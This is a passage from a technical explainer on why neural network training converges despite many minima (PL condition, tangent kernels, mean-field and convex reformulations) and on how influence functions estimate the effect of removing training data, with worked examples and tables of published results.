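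Bu and colleagues also had to change the bound before applying it to networks. They replaced the lowest loss with the loss that training approaches in the limit, and they replaced the distance D with a fitted number, since a network has infinitely many minima and no single one to measure from.

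## Convergence proofs that allow many minima

A proof that training succeeds only has to show that the loss falls to its lowest value, not where the weights end up. Some proofs keep only the inequality from strong convexity that the fixed-rate argument needs. Others analyse the network's outputs, the distribution of its units or an equivalent convex problem instead of individual weights.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

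A loss L with lowest value L* satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition (PL condition) on a region if, for some μ > 0,

½ ||gradient||² ≥ μ × (L(w) - L*)

at every point of the region. The slope can then vanish only where the loss is lowest. For a parabola (h/2)x², the two sides are equal when μ = h, so μ plays the part of a curvature.

As before, if the curvature is at most M, a gradient descent step of size 1/M lowers the loss by at least ||gradient||²/(2M). The PL condition makes this at least μ/M times the gap L(w) - L*, so

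new gap ≤ (1 - μ/M) × old gap.

This is the same rate as for strongly convex functions, but the proof does not assume convexity or refer to a particular minimiser. Boris Polyak published the result in 1963. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) showed that the condition is weaker than the main alternatives to strong convexity proposed over the previous 25 years. One of its examples is x² + 3 sin²(x), which is not convex but satisfies the condition everywhere with μ = 1/32.

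Linear regression with a duplicated input has the loss (a + b - 1)², which is minimised everywhere on the line a + b = 1. Half the squared norm of its gradient is exactly 4 times the loss, and M is also 4, so one gradient descent step of size 1/4 reaches the line from any starting point.

In the two-weight example,

½ ||gradient||² = 2(a² + b²) × (ab - 1)².

At each point, the condition therefore holds with μ = 2(a² + b²). On the valley, μ is at least 4, and at (c, 1/c) it equals the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. The zero eigenvalue along the valley does not violate the condition. At the origin, the gradient is zero but the loss is 1, so the condition fails on any region that contains this saddle.

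Deep networks also have critical points that are not global minimisers, as Karimi and colleagues note, so their losses cannot satisfy the condition everywhere. Theorists instead prove it on a region around the starting point and show that training never leaves. Under gradient flow, the square root of the loss gap falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance travelled. The whole path is therefore no longer than

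√(2 × starting gap / μ).

At the starting point (2, 0), the loss is 1. Every point within distance 1 of it has a² + b² ≥ 1, so μ = 2 works on this disc and the path has length at most 1. Gradient flow therefore stays in the disc and reaches the valley there, 0.49 from the start. The same argument fails from (1, 0), because any disc large enough to hold the path contains points too close to the origin. Training still succeeds from there because a² - b² stays at 1, which keeps a² + b² at 1 or more.

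With strong convexity, a small loss gap means that the weights are near the only minimiser. The PL condition still implies that they are near some minimiser, at a squared distance of at most 2/μ times the gap.

Karimi and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size η closes the gap to the minimum loss at a fixed rate, but only down to a floor proportional to η, because its gradients are noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that this floor disappears if the network can fit every example exactly, because each batch's gradient is then zero at a solution.

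### No convexity near a minimum

Liu and colleagues argue that the PL condition should replace convexity for overparameterised networks, whose losses are typically not convex even close to a global minimiser. The Hessian shows why. For one training target y and the loss (f(w) - y)², where f(w) is the network's output, it is

2 × (gradient of f)(gradient of f)ᵀ + 2(f(w) - y) × (Hessian of f).

The first term curves upwards in one direction and is flat in all the others. The second term changes sign where the weights cross the valley. If the Hessian of f has at least two nonzero eigenvalues, the sum of the two terms has a negative eigenvalue on at least one side of the valley, arbitrarily close to the minimiser. In the two-weight example, the Hessian of f has eigenvalues 1 and -1, which explains the negative curvature where ab > 1.

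The PL condition depends on first derivatives instead. For N targets, these derivatives define the tangent kernel K, an N × N matrix whose entry for targets i and j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j with respect to the weights. For the average squared error, the condition holds with μ = 2λ/N, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. In the two-weight example, K is the single number a² + b².

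The smallest eigenvalue of K falls to zero only if the N gradients become linearly dependent. In a network with n weights, where n > N, Liu and colleagues expect this to happen on a set with n - N + 1 fewer dimensions than the weight space. In the two-weight example, the set is just the origin. For the digit classifier, with 932,362 weights and 600,000 targets, it has 332,363 fewer dimensions. Training is unlikely to land on such a thin set, but μ is also small near it, so the guaranteed convergence rate there is slow.

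When there are more targets than weights, as is usual for language models, K is always singular, so no region satisfies the condition for every possible choice of targets. Liu and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition that has to hold only while the loss is above some threshold. They conjecture that many large systems satisfy it throughout training.

The condition can also fail near a minimum. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* proves that, for the student-teacher networks it studies, the condition fails around every global minimum where the loss is differentiable. The loss in this setting averages over all possible inputs, so no finite number of weights exceeds the number of constraints.

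For such degenerate minima there is a more general tool, the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality. A common form is

||gradient|| ≥ c × (L(w) - L*)^θ

near the point in question, where c is positive and θ lies between 0 and 1. The PL condition is the case θ = 1/2. The loss w⁴ violates it near zero but satisfies the general inequality with θ = 3/4, and under gradient flow its loss falls in proportion to 1/t² instead of exponentially. Jentzen and colleagues use this approach because it covers networks with analytic activation functions, such as tanh. The price is a weaker conclusion. L* becomes the loss at whichever critical point is nearby, so the proof shows that training settles down, possibly at a saddle or a bad local minimum.

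### Very wide networks

To get a fixed rate from the tangent kernel, a proof must keep its smallest eigenvalue away from zero throughout training. If the network is wide enough, the kernel hardly changes at all. Jacot and colleagues proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Under gradient flow, the list e of errors on the training examples obeys

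de/dt = -(2/N) K e.

When K is constant, this equation is linear and no longer contains the weights. The component of the error along each eigenvector of K shrinks at its own constant rate, and the smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the approximating problem as convex.

A sum of h two-weight units shows why width has this effect:

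f(x) = (1/√h) × (a₁b₁ + ... + a_h b_h) x.

If half the units start at (1, 1) and half at (1, -1), so that the output is zero, and the network trains on input 1 with desired output 1, the final weights have an exact formula.

| Units h | Growth of a weight that starts in a (1, 1) unit | Growth of K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.005% |

The weights travel a total distance of about 0.7 at every width. Wider networks spread this distance over more weights, so each weight moves less.

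The proofs require very wide networks. In the bound of Liu and colleagues, the width grows in proportion to the number of training examples and to R^(6L+2), where R is the distance from the start that the proof must cover and L is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, doubling R multiplies the required width by about a million. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, review later results with milder requirements, most of which still need a width polynomial in the number of examples. They also cite Hanin and Nica's finding that the kernel's random variation grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Deep networks therefore need extra width to keep the kernel constant.

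The theory leaves out feature learning, meaning changes in what the hidden units respond to. With a fixed kernel, the network behaves like a linear model whose features come from the random starting weights. Training adjusts how the network combines these features but hardly alters them. Like many researchers, Huang and Deng (2026) call this the "lazy" regime in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

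*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model, not just a very wide one, can train this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. The two-weight example does so from (10, 0), where a ends at 10.0005 and b at about 0.1, almost as if a had been frozen. The disc argument also needs a large starting weight, since it works from (s, 0) only if s is at least 2. These starts are easy to analyse partly because one of the two weights barely changes.

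Liu and colleagues prove that a wide network with a nonlinear output layer satisfies the PL condition near its initial weights, even though its kernel generally changes during training.

### A network as a distribution of units

Dividing the sum over units by h instead of √h changes the picture completely. In the example above, the weights of the (1, 1) units now grow by 55% at every width, so the hidden layer keeps learning however wide it is. The output is an average over units, and it depends only on how the units are distributed:

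f(x) = average of φ(x; θ) over units θ drawn from ρ.

Here θ is one unit's weights, φ is its contribution and ρ is the distribution of units. Theorists call this the mean-field view.

The network's output is linear in the distribution ρ, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in ρ. Reordering the h units leaves ρ unchanged, because a distribution has no order, so all h! reordered copies of a solution correspond to the same ρ.

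Convexity in ρ concerns averages of distributions, so it does not imply that the weights of two networks can be averaged. For example, averaging the weights of the two solutions (1, 1) and (-1, -1) gives the saddle, but averaging their distributions gives a network with half its units at (1, 1) and half at (-1, -1), which has zero loss. In general, mixing two networks' distributions in equal parts gives one wider network that contains the units of both and outputs the average of their outputs, as an ensemble does.

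The minimiser is still not unique. A distribution with every unit at (2, 0.5) also has zero loss, as does any mixture of it with the others. The loss is convex in ρ but not strictly convex.

Convexity in ρ alone does not prove convergence, because gradient descent moves units and cannot mix distributions directly. If every unit starts at (0, 0), no unit ever moves and the loss stays at 1. In 2018, Chizat and Bach proved that if the flow converges and the starting distribution is spread out enough, the limit is a global minimum. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen instead added noise to training.

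Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, apply the noisy version to a single attention layer, with attention heads as the units. Adding random noise of strength β to each head's movement has the same effect as adding β∫ρ log ρ to the objective. This term, the negative entropy scaled by β, is strictly convex, so the minimiser becomes unique. They prove that training approaches it exponentially fast.

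For two-weight units, we can compute the unique minimiser. With weight decay k = 0.05 and β = 0.01, it is a normal distribution centred on the origin, in which a and b each have variance 1.00 and their covariance is 0.95. The average of ab is therefore 0.95, close to the target of 1, although few individual units have ab near 0.95. Flipping the signs of all the units leaves this distribution unchanged. It is unique because it covers all the symmetry copies at once.

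The speed guarantee also assumes that a logarithmic Sobolev inequality holds throughout training. Liu and Herty point out that strong enough weight decay ensures this. In this example, if the average output starts at zero, that would require k > 1. Without noise, weight decay that strong makes the zero network the best one, so this easy way to satisfy the assumption would stop the network from learning.

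### Deeper networks and transformers

Stacking layers breaks the linearity in ρ, because each layer's output changes what the next layer's units do. For deep transformers, Liu and Herty prove only a local result, which requires training to start with a small enough loss. As far as they know, it is an open problem whether deep transformers converge from every start or can have bad local minima in this limit.

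Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, prove a more detailed local theorem. Their transformers have attention layers only, infinitely many of them, and each layer may have infinitely many heads. Gradient flow reaches zero loss at an exponential rate if

starting loss < C λ³ / N³,

where N is the number of training examples, C is a constant and λ measures the smallest eigenvalue of part of the tangent kernel at the start. Even if λ stays the same, doubling the number of examples cuts the permitted starting loss by a factor of eight. Barboni and colleagues show that λ is positive for suitably spread starting weights and almost every randomly drawn set of tokens.

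The convergence proof also uses a modified transformer. Its key matrix is fixed, which removes the query-key symmetry of ordinary attention, and its query has a trainable bias, which breaks another invariance. Neither change reduces what the layer can compute, and fixing the key is a technical convenience. But the proof covers a transformer with fewer symmetries than the ones people train.

Other recent work proves the PL condition for small transformers on specific tasks. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a single-layer transformer learns to imitate one gradient descent step for logistic regression. The transformer cannot reach zero loss because it learns a normalised version of the step, but the proof still gives a fixed convergence rate. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026)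 proves the condition only for training after an initial period, so that period needs a separate argument.

Zheng and colleagues prove convergence without requiring a large width. They train a network of fixed size through a series of small problems, each of which penalises large changes in the function, and prove convergence to the unique solution of each problem. However, they assume that every small change of the weights changes the function, which makes the minimiser locally unique again. A continuous symmetry violates this assumption. The two-weight example violates it everywhere, because its function depends only on the product ab.

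### An exact convex problem for two-layer ReLU networks

Pilanci and Ergen (2020) found a convex problem with exactly the same lowest loss as a ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight decay. The result holds for finite networks with enough units, and one more unit than the number of training examples always suffices.

The earlier two-weight example with weight decay illustrates the idea. Minimizing the loss over a and b for each fixed product p = ab gives (p - 1)² + 2k|p|, which is strictly convex in p even though the loss is not convex in a and b.

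ReLU units are more complicated because each one is active on some training examples and off on the others. Pilanci and Ergen list every activation pattern a unit can have on the data. Once the pattern is fixed, a unit's output is linear in its weights, so they give each pattern its own variables and add linear constraints that keep the unit consistent with its pattern.

For the |x| network without biases, trained on the inputs -1 and 1, there are two useful patterns. Let p be the network's output at 1 and q its output at -1. The convex problem is to minimise

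½(p - 1)² + ½(q - 1)² + 2k(|p| + |q|),

and for k < 1/2 the only solution is p = q = 1 - 2k. Ordinary training got stuck in half its runs because both units had the same pattern. The convex problem has no such trap, since a variable for the missing pattern is always available.

The drawback is the number of patterns. A thousand training examples in general position have 2,000 patterns if the inputs have two dimensions, and about 5 × 10²¹ if they have ten. The number of patterns grows polynomially with the number of examples but exponentially with the dimension of the data. For images, solvers can only use a sample of the patterns, so they may miss the best network.

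The reformulation also describes the set of optimal networks. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci showed in 2021 that every optimal network corresponds to a solution of the convex problem, up to reordering its units and splitting or merging units with proportional weights. The solutions form a convex set, but the corresponding networks need not all compute the same function. For example, suppose the inputs -2, -1, 1 and 2 have desired outputs 2, 1, 1 and 2, and weight decay does not apply to the biases. A unit with input weight u and output weight v changes the slope of the function by |uv| and adds at least 2k|uv| to the penalty. Any exact fit must raise the slope from -1 to 1, so its penalty is at least 4k. Both |x| and max(|x|, 1) achieve this minimum, but at x = 0 the first equals 0 and the second equals 1.

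### Which minimum training reaches

The PL condition gives a rough limit on how far training can move the weights, but many minimisers usually lie within that distance. In linear regression with a duplicated input, gradient descent never changes a - b, the difference between the weights on the two copies. It goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from (1, -1) to (1.5, -0.5), each time reaching the minimiser closest to the start. A very wide network in the lazy regime behaves like a linear model, so it also ends near the closest solution. Two runs with different random starts then have the same convergence guarantee but generally learn different functions.

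In the mean-field proofs without noise, the solution reached also depends on the initialization. Adding an entropy term removes this dependence for the distribution of weights, but a finite network is only a sample from that distribution, and two samples have different weights. In the convex reformulation, several solutions can tie for the optimum, and the one returned depends on the solver unless a further criterion is added to select one.

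If gradient flow starts from fixed initial weights and converges, the final weights still depend only on the data. In the regression example, with training started at the origin, raising the desired output from 1 to 1.1 moves the final weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55). The derivative of the final weights with respect to the data exists here, although the Hessian has no inverse. The formula -H⁻¹g cannot give this derivative, because the derivative depends on the starting point and the training method as well as on the loss.

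## Influence functions: predicting the effect of removing training data

The formula -H⁻¹g is still the core of influence functions, the best-known method for estimating how a trained model would differ if one training example were missing. Retraining without the example gives the answer directly, but takes one training run per example. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017.

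The method can be very informative when its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing most of the young children who had not returned. As a result, the model made many mistakes about children. For one of these mistakes, the formula gave the four children left in the training set 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

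### The formula and its assumptions

Let L be the average loss over n training examples, w* the trained weights and ℓ the loss on one example. Let w(ε) minimise L + εℓ, the loss with a little extra weight ε on that example. Setting ε = -1/n removes the example.

1. At a minimiser the gradient is zero, so (gradient of L at w(ε)) + ε × (gradient of ℓ at w(ε)) = 0.
2. Write w(ε) = w* + Δ. For small ε and Δ, the left side is approximately (gradient of L at w*) + HΔ + εg, where H is the Hessian of L at w* and g is the gradient of ℓ there.
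3. The gradient of L at w* is zero, which leaves HΔ ≈ -εg.
4. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives Δ ≈ -εH⁻¹g.

Removing the example therefore moves the weights by about H⁻¹g/n. The loss on a test example with gradient g_test changes by about g_test · H⁻¹g/n.

The derivation needs L + εℓ to have a single minimiser before step 1, because otherwise w(ε) would not be a function of ε. Step 2 relies on uniqueness again when it assumes that w(ε) is close to w*. Step 3 requires that training converged, and step 4 requires an invertible Hessian.

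All of this holds in the two-weight example when a is frozen at 1. In the earlier case, where 99 desired outputs were 1 and one was 0, deleting the 0 moved b by 0.01. The Hessian is 2 and the deleted example's gradient is 1.98, so the formula gives a predicted change of 1.98/(2 × 100) = 0.0099.

Koh and Liang also showed how to use the formula without building the Hessian. For each test example, they solve for H⁻¹g_test using only Hessian-vector products, then score each training example with one dot product.

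### Repairs for a singular Hessian

If both weights are trainable, step 4 fails because the Hessian at (1, 1) has two identical rows and therefore no inverse. Suppose the desired output changes from 1 to 1 + e, for small e. Every retrained network that fits it has ab = 1 + e, so the slope should change by exactly e. But these networks form a curve of minimisers, and the loss does not determine which point on the curve replaces (1, 1).

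Koh and Liang's fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds λ to every eigenvalue. They tested it on an image classifier with 2,616 weights. The classifier had not converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. With λ = 0.01, the predicted changes in test loss for the 100 most influential training examples had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes, which they measured by deleting each example and continuing training from the existing weights.

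Damping changes the answer, though. In the two-weight example, let h = 2(a² + b²) be the curvature across the valley. The damped formula then gives a slope change of eh/(h + λ).

| Method | Slope change at (1, 1) | Slope change at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | e | e |
| Formula without damping | undefined | undefined |
| Damping 0.01 | 0.998e | 1.000e |
| Damping 1 | 0.8e | 0.995e |
| Damping 5 | 0.44e | 0.98e |

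The two networks compute the same function, yet with damping 1 their estimates differ by about a fifth. Damping is equivalent to penalising the squared distance from the current weights. To fit the new target, the weights have to move 0.71e from (1, 1) but only 0.1e from (10, 0.1), so the penalty limits the first network's change more. Reordered and sign-flipped copies of a network get identical estimates, because reordering and sign flips preserve distances.

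The ResNets of Schioppa and colleagues had an eigenvalue near -5, so even a damping of 5 would not make every eigenvalue positive. If the damping is too small, the formula moves the weights uphill along that eigenvalue's direction instead of downhill. Many researchers avoid the problem by damping the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, instead of the full Hessian.

The theorem of Schioppa and colleagues also covers training that stopped early, with a nonzero gradient. In that case, the formula gives a first-order estimate of the nearby point where the changed loss has the same gradient. The theorem doesn't require convexity, only a non-singular Hessian. But if the loss has an unbroken continuous symmetry, the Hessian is singular at every minimum the symmetry moves, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

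For singular Hessians, they hold the weights fixed along the zero-eigenvalue directions and apply the theorem to the rest. In the two-weight example, this gives a slope change of exactly e at both points. For large networks, they approximate the remaining directions with the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The cut-off is another setting to choose, and it has no obvious place in a language model because the eigenvalues fall smoothly towards zero.

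Even without damping, influence functions can give different predictions for two networks that compute the same function. Take f(x) = abx + c, trained on input 1 with desired output 1. The weights (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0) and (10, 0.1, 0) both give f(x) = x. If the desired output is raised by e, the predicted output for input 2 rises by 1.67e in the first network and 1.99e in the second. Both numbers are correct if training continues from those weights in small steps. The rise is larger in the second network because its large weight makes the slope learn much faster than the bias.

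### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the first broad test of the formula on neural networks. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. They removed the most influential examples one at a time, retrained the network after each removal, and compared the predicted ranking with the actual one using the Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). With weight decay, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

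They then tested image classifiers. These are the correlations for the test image with the highest loss, over the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
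| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay gives many flat directions positive curvature, so it should help if those directions cause the problem. It did help every network on MNIST, but VGG13 and ResNet18 did better without it on CIFAR-10, so flat directions can't be the whole explanation.

Accuracy also depended on which training images were chosen. On the small network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential images, as Koh and Liang had found, but much worse for images at the 30th percentile of influence.

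On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, all the correlations were below 0.15, probably because of the retraining itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes over the full training set, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. Deleting one image in 1.2 million could hardly have an effect that large.

### What the damped formula approximates

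*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch to five sources. Two are approximation errors, one from treating the effect as linear in ε and the other from solving for the inverse Hessian only approximately. The other three are differences between what the formula estimates and what retraining measures.

When the loss has many minimisers, the effect of removing a training example can depend on whether the model is retrained from scratch or from its trained weights. With a unique minimiser, both end at the same point. Suppose the model f(x) = abx + c starts at a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, and trains on the inputs 1 and 2 with desired outputs 1 and 2, so that it learns f(x) = x. If the second example is then deleted, further training from the trained weights changes nothing, because the first example already has zero loss. The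 influence formula also predicts no change, because the deleted example was fitted perfectly and its loss has zero gradient. But retraining from scratch gives f(x) = 0.58x + 0.42, which lowers the output at 2 from 2 to 1.58.

The other two differences come from damping, which keeps the estimate near the current weights, and from incomplete training. If the original training stopped early, retraining also continues it, which can change the network more than the deletion does. Bae and colleagues consider this a nuisance in the retraining test, not a fault of the formula.

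They then defined an objective that the damped formula does approximate. Let w_s be the final weights, converged or not. The new weights minimise the sum of

- a penalty for changing the network's outputs on the training data, averaged over the examples,
- minus ε times the loss on the example to be removed (ε is now how much weight it loses),
- (λ/2) times the squared distance from w_s.

For squared error, the first term is the average of (new output - old output)². For other losses that are convex in the output, it is the corresponding Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above its tangent at the old one. Bae and colleagues call the solution, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function.

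When ε = 0, the two remaining terms are never negative and are both zero at w_s, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The distance term is positive everywhere else, so w_s is the only minimiser. The construction makes the minimiser unique by changing the problem, and 0.8e at (1, 1) is the correct first-order answer for the changed problem.

To compare the targets, Bae and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and deleted random training examples one at a time. The Spearman correlations between the formula's estimates and the measured changes in test loss were as follows.

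| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The formula's predictions had essentially no relation to the results of retraining from scratch. Many of the numbers Basu and colleagues found were much higher, probably in part because they looked at the most influential examples. They usually continued training from the trained weights, but in one check they also retrained from scratch and found similar correlations. In a two-layer transformer trained for ten passes over a small news corpus, incomplete training was the largest source of mismatch.

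Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact retraining. That seems right for debugging, but it is less convincing for predicting what the model would have been like without certain data, because the new objective measures only changes close to the existing weights.

### Influence that fades

Long retraining is a problem even when it starts from the trained weights. Schioppa and colleagues compared two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of batches, one of which weighted some examples slightly differently in the loss. They proved an upper bound on the distance between the runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, and in experiments with BERT and a ResNet the distance itself grew exponentially.

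Negative curvature can make small parameter differences grow during training. A gradient descent step with step size η multiplies a small difference along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 - ημ. If μ is -5 and η is 0.01, the difference grows by 5% per step and about 130-fold in 100 steps.

Schioppa and colleagues measured how long the predictions stay accurate as training continues. They took 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of each training example in turn, continued training, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss after every step. For BERT, the correlation was high for a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and also declined. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning, but not of retraining in general.

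To fix a wrong prediction, they used the formula to find the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far better than relabelling random examples whose label matched the wrong prediction, but for the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

### Predicting a distribution of retrained models

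When training starts from random weights, the effect of changing the data depends on the random seed. Earlier, training abx + c from three starting points gave three functions that fit the same example. Raising that example's target output by e changes the three functions' outputs at x = 2 by different amounts.

| Start (a, b, c) | Function learned | Change in output at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.06x + 0.94 | 1.11e |
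| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.58x + 0.42 | 1.54e |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.93x + 0.07 | 1.65e |

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing a model from a probability distribution and predict how this distribution changes when the training data change. Removing an example can change the distribution without changing its average. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions of separate runs spread out much more.

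This also explains some of the poor results in earlier tests. Deleting one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so comparing a single pair of runs mostly measures the effect of the random seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well, but that it takes many runs to distinguish this distribution from that of the original models.

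They also recovered the influence formula without convexity. They start from unrolled differentiation, which computes the derivative of the final weights by following the training run step by step. Let r be the derivative of the current weights with respect to how much the example is down-weighted. Each step multiplies r by I - ηH, with H computed on the current batch. If the batch contains the example, the step also adds η/B times the example's gradient, where B is the batch size. Unlike the influence formula, this calculation accounts for the path training took.

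Under their assumptions, r converges to H⁺g plus a component along the flat directions of the minimum. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. So the influence formula still holds with H⁺ in place of H⁻¹, up to a term that depends on the training history. In the two-weight example, this term moves the weights along the valley and has no first-order effect on the slope. Moving along flat directions that come from spare capacity, however, can change the outputs on new inputs.

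In a regression task on concrete strength, the missing component was tiny for the measured outputs. Late in training, the changes predicted by the two methods had a correlation of about 90%.

The theorem's assumptions are weaker than convexity, but they still require the step sizes to shrink towards zero, the run to end at a local minimum, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima to stay above some fixed positive number. If the run converges to a saddle, the derivative diverges. The language model that Meterez and colleagues measured had negative eigenvalues at the end of training and no gap between its zero and nonzero ones, so the theorem doesn't obviously apply to models like it.

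Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't follow the training path. They assume trained weights have probability proportional to exp(-βL) for large β, which concentrates them near the global minima. For small ε, moving every sampled model by the influence formula's step then gives the best approximation to the distribution under the changed loss. The proof requires the loss on the example in question to be the same at every global minimum.

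### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They sample many weight settings near the trained weights, with settings of lower loss more likely, and record the loss of each training example and each test example at every sample. The influence of training example i on test example j is then

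-(covariance of the two losses across the samples).

If the losses on i and j rise and fall together as the network's weights vary, emphasizing i more in training would also lower the loss on j. This covariance exists whether or not the Hessian has an inverse, and the sampling works for any differentiable network.

To keep the samples near the trained weights, Kreer and colleagues penalize squared distance from those weights, just as damping does. They show that to first order their method gives the damped influence function, so it has the same dependence on scale. If the samples stay close to the trained weights and the penalty has strength 1, the covariance gives 0.8e at (1, 1) and 0.995e at (10, 0.1), as before. Any advantage has to come from the higher-order terms or from needing less computation.

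They tested the covariance method by retraining a ResNet-9 on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checking how well each method ranked the resulting test losses. They compared it mainly with EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix layer by layer with factors that are quick to invert. The covariance method did slightly better on small subsets and slightly worse on large ones, though the difference on large subsets was within the margin of error. It also took about five times as long as EK-FAC.

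On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest models they compared, which were Pythia language models, it ran about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. They didn't retrain models of that size, so this result is only about speed.

### Language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the damped Gauss-Newton version, with EK-FAC, to models of up to 52 billion parameters. It approximates the proximal Bregman response because a singular Hessian leaves no unique response to approximate. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adopts the same target for the same reason when it uses influence scores to weight the data for steering a model's internal activity.

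Nobody can check such scores by retraining a model of that size once per example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore trained smaller, GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical constructions, they removed every sentence their filter identified as containing it and trained a second model on the rest. Removing sentences with licensed negative polarity items, such as "anymore", lowered accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. They then took the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, and checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

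These are the best results for each kind of property, as the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained it.

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% |
| Question word order, and negative polarity items | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
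| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. BM25, a keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly and tied with the best influence method on question word order, but did worse elsewhere.

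The influence method that replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix was consistently the weakest of the three. Curvature seems to be useful even when the Hessian has no exact inverse.

The rankings above also compare the influence on a correct sentence with the influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. Most users would have only the scores for the correct sentence, which were not good enough on their own for reflexives and negative polarity items. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed for each set-up, so some of the questions that "only the full model got right" may reflect differences between runs. This is most likely for the fact questions, since removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

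Finding relevant text is also an easier test than predicting how the model would change if that text were removed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes between checking predictions against models retrained on random subsets of the data and checking whether known supporting examples rank first. A method can pass the second test and still be wrong about how much a deletion would change the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about data influence.

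### Deleting data from networks

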